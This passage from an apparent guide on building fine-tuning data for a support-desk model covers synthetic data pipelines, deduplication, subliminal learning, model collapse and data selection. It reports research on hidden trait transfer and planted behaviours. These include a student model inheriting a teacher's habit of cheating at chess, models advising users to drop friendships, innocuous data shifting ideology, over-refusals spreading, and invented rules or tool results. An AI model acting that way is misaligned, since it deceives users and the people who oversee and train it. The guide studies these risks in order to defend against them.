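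None of these explanations is established. According to Domingues and colleagues, each rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested them against one another. If Li and colleagues are right about closeness, the shop should look for side effects in other dealings with customers, such as complaints and cancellations, before checking unrelated subjects.

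*When every example is defensible*

Checking each example for errors doesn't remove the risk. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, most of them factually defensible and all acceptable to a content filter. Training on 200 dry, academic answers with a right-wing view of economics moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-wing answers to the same questions moved it to the left. When asked openly what it thought of various groups of people, the model trained on the right-wing answers gave extreme responses 28% of the time, up from 0% before training. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the difference.

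One dataset, which resembles something a shop might use, contained 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range that studies had tested. The answers merely stressed whatever favoured the product and ended by urging the customer to buy. On a separate test with users who expressed dangerous delusions, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

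A reviewer reading those 50 answers one at a time would have had no factual reason to reject any of them. The slant is easier to see across the whole set, so the desk should also read its demonstrations in batches and note what they consistently leave out, such as a product's drawbacks or the customer's right to a refund.

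## Using examples written by models

The shop's archive contains few refund requests with a wrong postcode, because few customers give one. A clerk could invent twenty in a morning, and a language model could write a thousand in the same time. A synthetic example is a demonstration in which a model wrote the request, the response or both. The model that writes it is called the teacher and the model that trains on it is called the student, even if they are copies of the same model.

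Wang and colleagues popularised the method with *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which GPT-3 wrote new instructions and responses starting from 175 tasks written by people. In 2023 a Stanford group trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA, on about 52,000 examples written by a stronger OpenAI model. Both models are long outdated, but researchers still use the requests in Alpaca's training data for experiments.

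### From seed requests to an audited dataset

For the shop, a pipeline might run as follows:

1. Clerks write 50 seed requests, each with its order record and system message.
2. The teacher reads a few seeds at a time and writes new requests with new records.
3. It writes several responses to each request.
4. A program and a checking model reject responses that break a rule.
5. Another program removes near-duplicates.
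6. A clerk reads a random sample of what remains.

Sampling several responses helps when the teacher is often wrong. If each response has an independent 60% chance of being usable, at least one of four will be usable 97% of the time. But if the teacher gets the refund rule wrong, all four will probably contain the same mistake.

IBM's *Safety Refusal*, a guide to part of its data-generation software, describes a working pipeline for refusals. Given three seed examples, a small Granite model writes new harmful requests. A program removes near-duplicates, and then a second model, Granite Guardian, keeps only the requests it classifies as harmful. The first model then writes refusals, following lists of what they may and may not contain, and Guardian keeps the ones it classifies as safe. The guide mentions no human audit. Its sample refusal begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that",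 the kind of stock opening that increased over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments. The filter on requests also discards borderline ones, so a team would have to produce the harmless half of its contrast pairs separately.

Removing duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. To compare two texts, the company lists every run of seven consecutive characters in each and calculates

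$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of runs the texts share divided by the number of different runs in both together. It treats two training samples as duplicates if $J$ is at least 0.95, and lowers the threshold to 0.80 if one of them belongs to a test.

Those thresholds would work badly on short customer messages. A message of 60 characters has 54 such runs, and changing one digit in the middle changes seven of them. The two versions share 47 of 61 distinct runs, so $J$ is 0.77 and both stay in the dataset. The desk should replace order numbers, names and amounts with placeholders before comparing messages. It should also exempt its contrast pairs, because a filter that compares only requests would delete one of the two examples in which different customers ask where order 58131 is going. The filter may still miss paraphrases, since they can have few runs in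 common.

### Who writes the response

A stronger teacher model can write examples of work that the student model can't yet do, such as a clear handover of a complicated dispute. But the student also trains on the teacher's habits and on facts it may not have learned, and training on unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate elsewhere.

The student can also generate its own examples, and a filter then keeps only the good ones. Reflection AI had an earlier version of its model attempt coding, mathematics and search tasks, and trained on the attempts that passed checks for correctness and quality. For responses that should draw on the model's own knowledge, it often used older versions of Beam. But like Yu's filter, this method can't supply a demonstration of something the student never does, such as asking for a postcode before paying a refund.

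A third option is to have a model rewrite a clerk's example, keeping the clerk's decision and improving only the wording. This suits archived transcripts in which the clerk acted correctly but wrote curtly. To pass the check, the rewritten response must contain the same action, amounts and conditions as the original.

### Repairing weak examples

Rewriting can also rescue examples that a quality filter would discard. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with about 300,000 public examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness. After corrections to the scores, 123,786 examples scored 2 or lower.

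The researchers grouped similar examples, picked representatives and had the model combine them in pairs. The pipeline then checked whether each new example kept the key terms and had a well-formed question, the necessary context and a direct answer. Each failure triggered a prewritten repair instruction for the next attempt. A second loop revised only the answer. If a loop reached its limit with some conditions unmet, the pipeline kept the version with the fewest failures.

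The rule-guided method produced 54,888 examples. Mistral 7B averaged 52.2 on five benchmarks when trained on them, and 45.6 when trained on examples made by combining the same weak material in a single step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 57.4 and 51.9. A model combined the weak examples in both versions, so the gain must come mostly from the rules and the repeated attempts. But GPT-4o-mini scored, wrote and checked the examples, and a manual audit still found answers that were unfaithful to their sources.

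The shop shouldn't combine two customers' cases, because the result would describe an order that never existed. It can borrow the repair instructions and apply them to one example at a time, leaving the order record unchanged.

| Fault | Repair instruction |
|---|---|
| The response states a rule that isn't in the context | Remove the rule, and hand the case over if nothing else settles it |
| The refund comes before the postcode check | Cut the transcript before the refund and ask for the postcode |
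| The response asks for "more details" | Name the missing fact |
| The response recites the system message | Tell the customer only what affects the request |

If the second attempt also fails, a clerk should rewrite the example or delete it. Keeping the least bad version may be acceptable for general instructions but not for refunds.

### Style without ability

A model trained on another model's responses can copy their style without gaining the other model's abilities. Gudibande and colleagues argued this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), after training open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters were impressed by the models' confident, well-organised prose and thought they were competitive with ChatGPT. But the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of abilities that the training data barely covered.

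Later results are more encouraging when the data covers the tested skills. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, all three student models scored higher on average after training on the repaired examples than after training on the full set of 300,000, on benchmarks that included mathematics and reasoning. A change of tone alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, although some of it may come from giving answers in the format the scorer expects.

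When a shop evaluates a model trained on another model's examples, reviewers should score the label, the fields and the tool calls separately from the prose, because a polite message about a refund looks the same whether or not the model checked the postcode.

### Invented rules and tool results

Suppose a customer asks to return opened headphones, and the policy in the context doesn't mention opened goods. The teacher may write that the shop accepts opened items within 30 days, since many shops do. It may also write that it checked with the courier when the trajectory contains no tool call. Both responses read well, but training on them teaches the student to make things up.

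Reflection AI built filters against this. To prepare Beam for conversation, it took real requests from a public collection and generated conversations of 1 to 32 turns with a simulated user. It removed those in which the model revealed its system instructions when nothing in the user's messages called for it. It also audited responses to time-sensitive questions and to tasks that needed live data or unavailable tools. To avoid encouraging fabrication, it removed examples in which the model had guessed instead of stating that it lacked the information or couldn't look it up.

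Examples with tool calls had to pass further checks. Each call had to name a known tool, have valid arguments and receive exactly one result. A judging model then checked that the facts in the response came from tool results, that the response followed the instructions and that the reasoning matched the actions. Another grader rejected examples with pasted raw output, useless calls or repeated calls. Some examples from public datasets had no reasoning, so Reflection AI had it written afterwards and checked that it fitted the actions. Reasoning written after a decision may give the wrong reasons for a right answer.

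The company describes these filters without giving their error rates. A shop that copies them has to measure how much they miss.

### What gets past the checker

Suppose the teacher writes 5,000 examples and 4% contain an invented rule. Without a check, 200 bad examples enter training. A checker that catches 80% of them removes 160 and leaves 40.

Those 40 are hard to find by hand. If the checker raised no false alarms, they are now 40 of 4,840 examples, or 0.8%. A clerk who reads a random 100 has a 43% chance of seeing none of them, and would need to read about 350 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Like the mislabelled late refunds, they do the most harm if they all concern one subject, such as opened goods.

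A second checker seems the obvious remedy. The number of bad examples that get past both is

$$200 \times P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

If the second checker also catches 80% of errors and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 errors remain. If it misses 90% of the 40 errors that the first one missed, 36 remain, so the second check catches only 4 more.

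A checker from the teacher's family may therefore be a poor choice. Models in a family usually share much of their training data, so if the 30-day rule was plausible enough for the teacher to write, a related model will probably accept it. IBM's pipeline has this weakness because both its models are Granite models, and Yang and colleagues' repair method has it too.

Reflection AI used models from the same family to write and judge its reinforcement-learning tasks in office work, so it added a filter from a different family. The filter voted three times on five kinds of defect and kept only about 42% of the tasks that the first judge had passed. The rejected tasks can't all be counted as errors the first judge missed, because the new filter may have been stricter or wrong.

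Giving the checker better information may help more than giving it another vote. The desk can show it the shop's policy and require it to copy out the sentence that supports each rule in the response. An ordinary program can then confirm that the sentence is in the policy. To estimate the catch rate, clerks can plant 50 invented rules and count how many the checker flags. Some of these rules should be dull and plausible, since the real errors will be too.

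### Narrow variety and inherited habits

Five thousand examples generated from 50 seeds may be just 100 rewordings of each of the same 50 situations. In its source of real conversations, Reflection AI found groups of requests that followed the same template, and it allowed at most three identical requests from each group. It also kept no more than three examples per tool-use task. Such caps prevent a few situations from dominating the data, but they don't add new ones.

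The shop can add them by having a program choose the situation and the teacher model write only the wording. Six subjects, four states of the order record, three tones and three lengths give 216 combinations. A program that uses each combination about 23 times will spread 5,000 examples more evenly than a teacher model told to "be diverse". Clerks should delete combinations that never occur.

A teacher model's mistaken refusals can enter the dataset unnoticed. If the teacher wrongly refuses to tell 15 of 100 customers their own delivery address, a check like IBM's, which tests only whether a response is safe, would keep all 15 refusals because they are harmless. The student would move towards refusing such requests 15% of the time. The pipeline needs a separate check for refusals of requests that the rule permits.

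Habits can also spread to other tasks. Reflection AI trained a version of Beam on tool-use tasks, some of which required the model to ask follow-up questions. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company reduced this through reinforcement learning, with one penalty for unnecessary content and another for withholding content, including by refusing without good reason. A team that uses only SFT would have to add demonstrations in which the model answers right away.

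Fine-tuning on even a harmless style may also change a model's behavior in other ways. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two open-weight models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and responses that showed only the first trait. The models began telling users to let their friendships drift away.

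Across three characters and both models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, but neither stage of training brought it out alone. The link was fairly specific, since one of the models gave no such advice when the researchers instead taught it to explain science like a teacher. The researchers planted these links deliberately, so the results don't show how often a model acquires them from ordinary text. But they are a reason to test for more than friendliness after training on a teacher model's friendly prose.

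### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The strangest risk is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Their design has four steps:

1. A system message tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a program discards any response that contains anything else.
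3. The student, a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the system message.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

A filter that searches for owls can't remove the trait, because the data doesn't mention them. One explanation is that the system message slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce each number, and training a student with the same starting weights to match those probabilities also moves its other behaviour towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes more specifically that the student learns to add a fixed direction to its activations, much as the system message did in the teacher. The researchers couldn't produce some preferences, such as those for raccoons and frogs, by adding such a direction, and those preferences also failed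 to transfer.

*More than a favourite animal*

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that matter more. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca requests, and filtered out anything about spelling or counting letters. A fresh copy trained on those answers got better at counting letters.

| Teacher's trait | Training data for the student | Student | Comparison |
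|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters | Text of 11,000 unrelated answers | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after training on the original model's answers |
| Answers in French if the request contains a female name | Teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with male names |
| Cheats at chess against a program | Teacher's probabilities for 100,000 number lists | Cheats in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the original model |

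The last two results are less relevant to a shop, because the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the text alone. With text alone, the French habit required 4.5 million number lists, reached 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

In another test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary formula that turns four numbers into four others. A student trained on the text of the teacher's responses, which were unrelated to the formula, always answered with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average.

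*How much depends on the base model*

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, an Nvidia model. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

Transfer between different models does occur, at least in small ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. With Pythia models of 160 million weights, 97% of students beat every control when they were copies of the teacher's base model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Both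 medians overstate the effect because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls.

*Is it caused by LoRA?*

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the rank of LoRA's added matrices, which is their narrow dimension (16 in the earlier example). Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they updated all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system message. A student that had learned to like wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of responses with the system message from its training and in 12.9% with no system message. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

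By November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Smaller ranks need a higher learning rate, and once the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, the rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%.

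The effect was not specific to LoRA. Penalties that keep the weights small or close to their original values also strengthened it, and so did using more unique examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. They reported each student's result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is close to a worst case.

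The shop faces this risk in a common arrangement, where an earlier version of its own model writes examples and a fresh copy of the same base model trains on them with LoRA. A teacher from another family lowers the risk but brings more unfamiliar facts. None of these experiments shows how much transfer happens in ordinary use, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that traits which arise naturally may transfer differently from those that researchers induce. If the shop suspects an old model has a bad habit, it can copy the control from the letter-counting experiment. It has the original base model answer the same requests, trains a second student on those answers and compares the two students.

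### Training on model output again and again

Suppose the shop trains a model, has it write next year's demonstrations, trains the next model on those alone, and repeats the process. If one message in 100 concerns gift cards and the model writes 100 examples, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none mentions a gift card. The next model then has no gift card examples to learn from. Pretraining would reduce the effect in practice, but each round can still lose rare cases that later rounds won't restore.

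Researchers call this decline model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, when a model loses rare content, from a late stage, when its output becomes narrow and repetitive. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) mathematically analyses the extreme case, in which the model ends up producing a single token.

The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data was added to real data instead of replacing it. If the shop keeps 1,000 examples written by clerks in every round, and ten of them concern gift cards, those ten stay in the training data.

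Even without collapse, a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic share keeps growing, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). The review *Context Collapse* reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further data from improving a model. It also cites the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training and that researchers use "collapse" for several different failures. The shop's case is milder than most of these because the shop fine-tunes a pretrained model and checks the examples it trains on.

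*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a sensible routine. In each round, the researchers start again from the same base model and train it on all the verified data so far, instead of training the latest model further. A strong labeller supplies the responses to the new requests, and the researchers count a drop in performance on held-out data as collapse.

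The shop can follow this only if it knows which of its data is real. Once the model starts answering customers, next year's archive will be full of its responses, which will look like transcripts from the desk. Every stored response therefore needs a field that records whether a clerk wrote it, a model wrote it, or a clerk edited a model's draft.

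## Choosing which examples to keep and how many

The shop now has archived transcripts, examples by its clerks and several thousand more by a model. That is probably more than it needs, and more than anybody can read closely. Five questions help a clerk decide whether to keep a pair:

1. Is the response correct?
2. Does it follow the procedure, with the steps in the right order?
3. Could somebody produce it from the context alone?
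4. Does it agree with the responses to similar requests?
5. Does it settle a case that the other examples leave open?

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* illustrates the third question with a model that compliments users' personal traits. If the training examples praise traits that never came up in the conversation, the model may learn to invent them. On the fourth question, the guide warns that if the people who wrote the data agreed on only 70% of extracted snippets, the model probably won't do better than that. Agreement alone isn't enough, because labels can be consistently wrong, as they were when the clerk labelled all 80 late refunds "return".

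The table applies the questions to four pairs.

| Request and context | Demonstrated response | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "No rush, but I think you took £18 twice for my mug." The record shows two payments for one order. | Hand the case over with a note that lists both payments | Keep |
| "Has order 60412 left yet?" The record shows dispatch on 3 March. | "Yes, it left on 3 March." | Keep |
| "My toaster arrived dented." The policy allows a replacement, but the context gives no delivery date for one. | Order the replacement and write "It will reach you on Thursday" | Repair |
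| "Please refund the £25 we agreed on the phone." The record doesn't mention a call. | Confirm the postcode and pay £25 | Reject |

The polite complaint about the mug passes all five questions, and it is valuable because most of the disputes in the dataset are angry. The question about order 60412 fails the fifth, since the dataset already has fifty like it. The desk keeps it anyway, because a dataset with only unusual cases would teach the model that such cases are more common than they are. The desk should remove routine pairs only when there are far too many of them.

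The toaster response has the right action but also an invented date, so deleting one sentence repairs it. The £25 refund example can't be repaired because nobody knows what the clerk promised on the phone, and any new response would contain a made-up policy.

A repaired example has to be checked again. When Yang and colleagues audited 30 of the examples their model had rebuilt from weak ones, 28 had clear questions, but only 18 had faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 passed every check. Models trained on the rebuilt examples still had the best average benchmark scores in the study, so a benchmark gain is weak evidence that the individual examples are right.

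### What automatic methods measure

Checking a pair takes a clerk a few minutes, so researchers have looked for scores that a program can calculate for a whole dataset. These scores miss errors like the one in the archived transcript, where a clerk paid a £42.00 refund before asking for the postcode.

AlpaGasus, a method from 2023, has ChatGPT grade every example and keeps the highest-graded ones. The refund transcript would probably get a good grade, because the clerk was polite and the right customer received the right amount. ChatGPT could catch the fault only if its instructions included the shop's rule.

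*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, which scores the complexity of the request and the quality of the response separately, then avoids near-duplicates. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, explain that for the complexity score, a small rating model reads the request and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 6. The scores are then averaged, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the complexity is 4.4. This score depends only on the request, so it would be the same whether the clerk asked for the postcode before or after the refund.

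*LESS* (2024) selects data for a particular job, starting from a few examples of it. For each of these target examples, a program calculates the direction of weight change that would lower the loss fastest. For each candidate, it calculates the direction in which a training step on it would move the weights. The more closely the two directions match, the more the candidate should help.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the best direction for the target is (3, 4). A candidate example that moves the weights along (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that direction and should help a great deal, while one that moves them along (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and should make no difference. A real model has far too many weights to compare full directions like this, so LESS uses only LoRA's added matrices, compresses each direction into a shorter list of numbers, and averages the similarity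 over several checkpoints.

LESS depends on the target examples being correct. If they show a refund being paid before the postcode is checked, LESS will look for more transcripts with the same mistake. Even with correct targets, the refund transcript might score well, since most of its text matches that of a proper refund.

GRAPE, from 2025, selects responses by how well they fit the student. It collects several responses to the same request from different models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. This is meant to work because the student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. But a student that tends to pay first will assign a higher probability to the pay-first response, so the method can favour the faults that training is supposed to remove.

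### Difficult examples and helpful ones

Other methods keep the examples that the model finds hardest. Many of them use perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. It is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and it rises as the response becomes less likely. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares the perplexity of a response $y$ with and without its request $x$:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ given } x}{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ alone}}$$

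If the request lowers the response's perplexity from 8 to 4, the IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the request hardly helped the model predict the response.

Han and Huang investigated whether difficult examples help a model with related ones. They placed each candidate before five related requests, as a worked example, and measured how far the IFD of those requests fell. In the case above, if the worked example lowers the perplexity from 4 to 3, the IFD falls from 0.5 to 0.375. They then ranked the examples in two datasets by difficulty and by how much they lowered the IFD of related requests.

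According to the paper's abstract, difficulty correlates negatively with helpfulness, but the paper's results contradict this. The rank correlations were +0.39 and +0.26, which the main text describes as positive but moderate. Harder examples therefore helped somewhat more on average, but difficulty was a poor guide to which examples helped most. The hardest tenth and the most helpful tenth overlapped by 10.1% in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

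Neither measure tests whether a response is correct. Wrong responses are often hard to predict, so selecting for difficulty would tend to keep them. In the earlier calculation, the premature refund call had a loss of 1.61, compared with 0.36 for the identity check. Selecting for helpfulness can keep errors that are repeated consistently. If all 80 late refunds have the same wrong label, each one makes the other 79 easier to predict.

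Han and Huang also trained models on the tenth of each dataset that scored highest on their helpfulness measure. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, generally picked these models' responses over those of models trained on everything. But training on the full dataset scored higher in all four combinations of model and data on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether responses meet stated requirements such as length and format. In one combination, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.8 with the full dataset, 42.4 with their selection and 36.9 with DEITA's. A shop whose software reads the model's output should give more weight to IFEval than to a judge's preferences.

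### Comparison with random selection

These methods looked good in early tests. *LESS* reports scores 2 to 5 points above random selection when each method kept 5% of the data. DEITA scored 6.46 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark after training on 6,000 examples, compared with 5.84 for a random 6,000. AlpaGasus scored only 5.61 on the same benchmark, though the cost of grading had limited it to choosing from 50,000 examples.

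The advantage over random selection was harder to find in larger collections. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used each method to choose 10,000 examples and compared the results with five random selections. No method did significantly better.

In a more recent comparison, Yang and colleagues used each method to choose 54,888 examples from the same pool of about 124,000. The table shows each method's average over five benchmarks.

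| Selection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| AlpaGasus | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| LESS | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| IFD | 42.2 | 49.8 |
| Response length | 42.7 | 57.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained twice on their full dataset, the averages had standard deviations of 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.3 for Llama, so LESS's leads of 1.4 and 2.1 points could be due to chance. IFD's deficits of about 6 and 5 points are harder to attribute to chance. Selecting by response length gave the best result for one model and nearly the worst for the other. The pool contained only examples that a rating model had scored poorly, so the quality-based methods had little to select from.

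LESS has the strongest evidence among the older methods, at least for small selections. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested selections of 500 to 10,000 examples on five tasks. With Llama 2 7B, LESS clearly did best on three of them. Random selection often did worse at small sizes but frequently caught up at larger ones. When the researchers drew examples from a different pool, methods that need less compute matched or beat LESS, and in some cases no selection improved on the model before fine-tuning.

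Results conflict on whether a random subset can train a better model than the full dataset. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), models trained on a random 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples did better than models trained on all of them, and AlpaGasus did better still. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that random subsets of Alpaca always did worse than the full dataset. The two studies used different student models and judges. According to *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best single method also changes with the task and model size.

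Selecting examples carefully can help a lot when the pool differs from the job. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that a good selection method can improve a model as much as doubling the number of examples. The gain was small when the pool and the target examples came from the same source, as they would if the shop selected from its own archive.

*Why random selection does well*

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They grouped training examples by the model's activations, then compared each group's share of the full dataset with its share of the selection. The closer the shares, the better the selection covered the data. Random selection covered the data better than selection by any of five difficulty scores. Across two models and three question-answering datasets, poorer coverage went with lower accuracy (rank correlations of −0.71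 to −0.90). The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove poorer coverage caused the lower accuracy.

They also tried selecting for coverage directly. To keep 500 examples, a program sorts the dataset into 500 groups and picks one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's much more varied data, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, usually by less than 1.5 points. A model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 47.4% for one trained on 500 random examples.

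Random selection can also produce much worse results than using all the data. On medical questions, Han and Huang's Llama model scored 29.5% after training on a random 30% of the data, 46.0% after training on the 30% they selected and 44.2% after training on all of it.

The shop already knows its subjects and rules, so it can get most of the benefit of coverage without these calculations. After removing the pairs that fail the first four questions, it can select at random within each behaviour, so that the many parcel questions don't leave too little room for the few late refunds. Grouping by activations might not keep parcel questions and late refunds apart, and it wouldn't separate a refund paid before the postcode check from one paid after it.

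### The response's share of the tokens

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (October 2026) tested some simpler measures in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They scored every example in two public datasets in four ways: total length, the ratio of response tokens to prompt tokens, how rare the words in the response were, and how similar the prompt and response were in meaning. For each measure, they sorted the examples into low, middle and high bins with about the same total number of tokens. They then trained two models separately on each bin, for 48 runs in total.

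The ratio of response to prompt was the most reliable predictor. Its high bin consistently gave lower perplexity on held-out examples than its middle and low bins. On one dataset, similarity in meaning between prompt and response also looked promising, but its high bin stood out less. On the other, FLAN, the middle similarity bin did best, but it contained 49.2% of the examples with the highest response ratios and lost its advantage after the researchers removed them. Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and responses hardly changed the results for the ratio.

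A likely reason is that the high bin contained more to learn from. In FLAN, the median example there had 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 answer tokens, compared with 113.5 prompt tokens and 3 answer tokens in the other bins. The same total length therefore included many more answer tokens. The study also used one random seed and covered only early training, and a judging model's scores for the answers overlapped heavily between bins.

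The result is a poor basis for filtering a support desk's data. A 300-token complaint with a 3-token label has a ratio of 0.01, while a 198-token refusal of a 40-token question has a ratio of about 5. A filter that kept the highest ratios would delete the sorting examples and keep the long refusals. It would also treat the bad refund transcript like a correct one, because moving the postcode question doesn't change the number of tokens. Necula and colleagues advise against using any single measure as a universal filter.

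### Starting with 50 examples

OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-crafted demonstrations and testing the result. If the model improves, more examples may improve it further. If it doesn't, the developer should rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more examples.

That advice is sensible, because more data often won't fix a lack of improvement. The prompt may already produce the right behaviour, the responses may depend on facts missing from the context, or the test may not measure what the examples teach. Fifty examples are enough to find this out with little effort, but they usually won't be enough for a whole desk. LIMA succeeded with 1,000 examples on general assistance, where models learn more of what they need during pretraining.

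### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the number of training examples. To draw one, the desk shuffles its demonstrations and trains four models from the same starting weights, one each on the first 125, the first 250, the first 500 and all 1,000. It then tests every model on the same held-out messages. In this invented example, the test contains 400 random messages and a separate set of 60 late-refund messages.

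| Training examples | Correct, random messages | Correct, late refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 84% | 30% |
| 250 | 88% | 35% |
| 500 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 70% |

OpenAI suggests a quicker version with two measurements, one using the full dataset and one using half of it. It expects each doubling of the data to bring a similar improvement, though that can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the table, successive doublings add 4, 3 and 2 points on random messages, so the next might add about 1, but the gains on late refunds are still growing.

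The clerks would need 50 hours to label another 1,000 random messages at three minutes each. If 2% of messages are about late refunds, the batch would contain about 20 late-refund messages. A clerk could collect or write 20 of these directly in about an hour.

Small differences on the curve may be noise. With 400 test messages, a score of 91% has a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 93%, so the desk should train on two or three random subsets of each size and average the results. Models trained on the smaller sets may also score lower partly because they stop training too early. If every model goes through its data three times, the one with 125 examples gets an eighth as many updates as the one with 1,000. Trying a few extra passes on the smaller sets would show how much this matters.

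Published curves are often fairly flat. In the study by Yang and colleagues, using all 54,888 rebuilt examples instead of a random fifth raised the average over four benchmarks by 1.7 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Llama, or about 0.7 and 1.0 points per doubling. An average can hide a behaviour that still has too few examples, so the shop needs a separate curve for each behaviour that matters.

### The rarest behaviour sets the size

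If late refunds are 2% of traffic, 500 random messages will contain about 10 of them, though anywhere from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. To collect 50, the desk would have to read about 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 messages. The other 2,450 would mostly repeat cases it already has.

A random sample is more likely to miss a rare branch of a behaviour than the behaviour itself. Suppose 2% of messages are refund requests, and the customer gives a wrong postcode in a tenth of them. That is one message in 500, so a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance (0.998 to the power of 500) of containing no such case. Finding 50 would take about 25,000 messages. With random sampling, the rarest case that the model must learn determines the size of the whole dataset.

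Deliberate sampling avoids most of this work. If the desk lists eight behaviours and collects 50 examples of each, it needs 400 demonstrations, plus enough routine messages for the model to keep handling ordinary traffic well. The number 50 is a starting point, and the separate learning curves show which behaviours need more. Sampling this way makes rare cases more common in training than in real traffic, so the desk may need to correct the model's probabilities as it would after balancing labels.

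The way the desk finds rare cases can add a misleading cue to the examples. A search for the word "overdue" returns only late refunds whose customers used that word, and the model may learn the word instead of the rule. Searching the order records is safer. A program that compares each return date with its refund date finds late refunds whatever the customer wrote. To find wrong postcodes, it can look for failed identity checks.

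Some cases leave no trace in the records, so the desk should still read a few hundred random messages and check how many of the rare cases in them the search had found. If the search found 7 of 10, it probably misses a substantial share, though 10 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The three it missed should go into the dataset first, because they are examples of what the search can't find.

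## Testing the trained model

The desk must keep some of the messages it collects out of training so that it can test what the model learned. OpenAI advises developers to set up these tests before fine-tuning, since otherwise they can't tell whether it helped.

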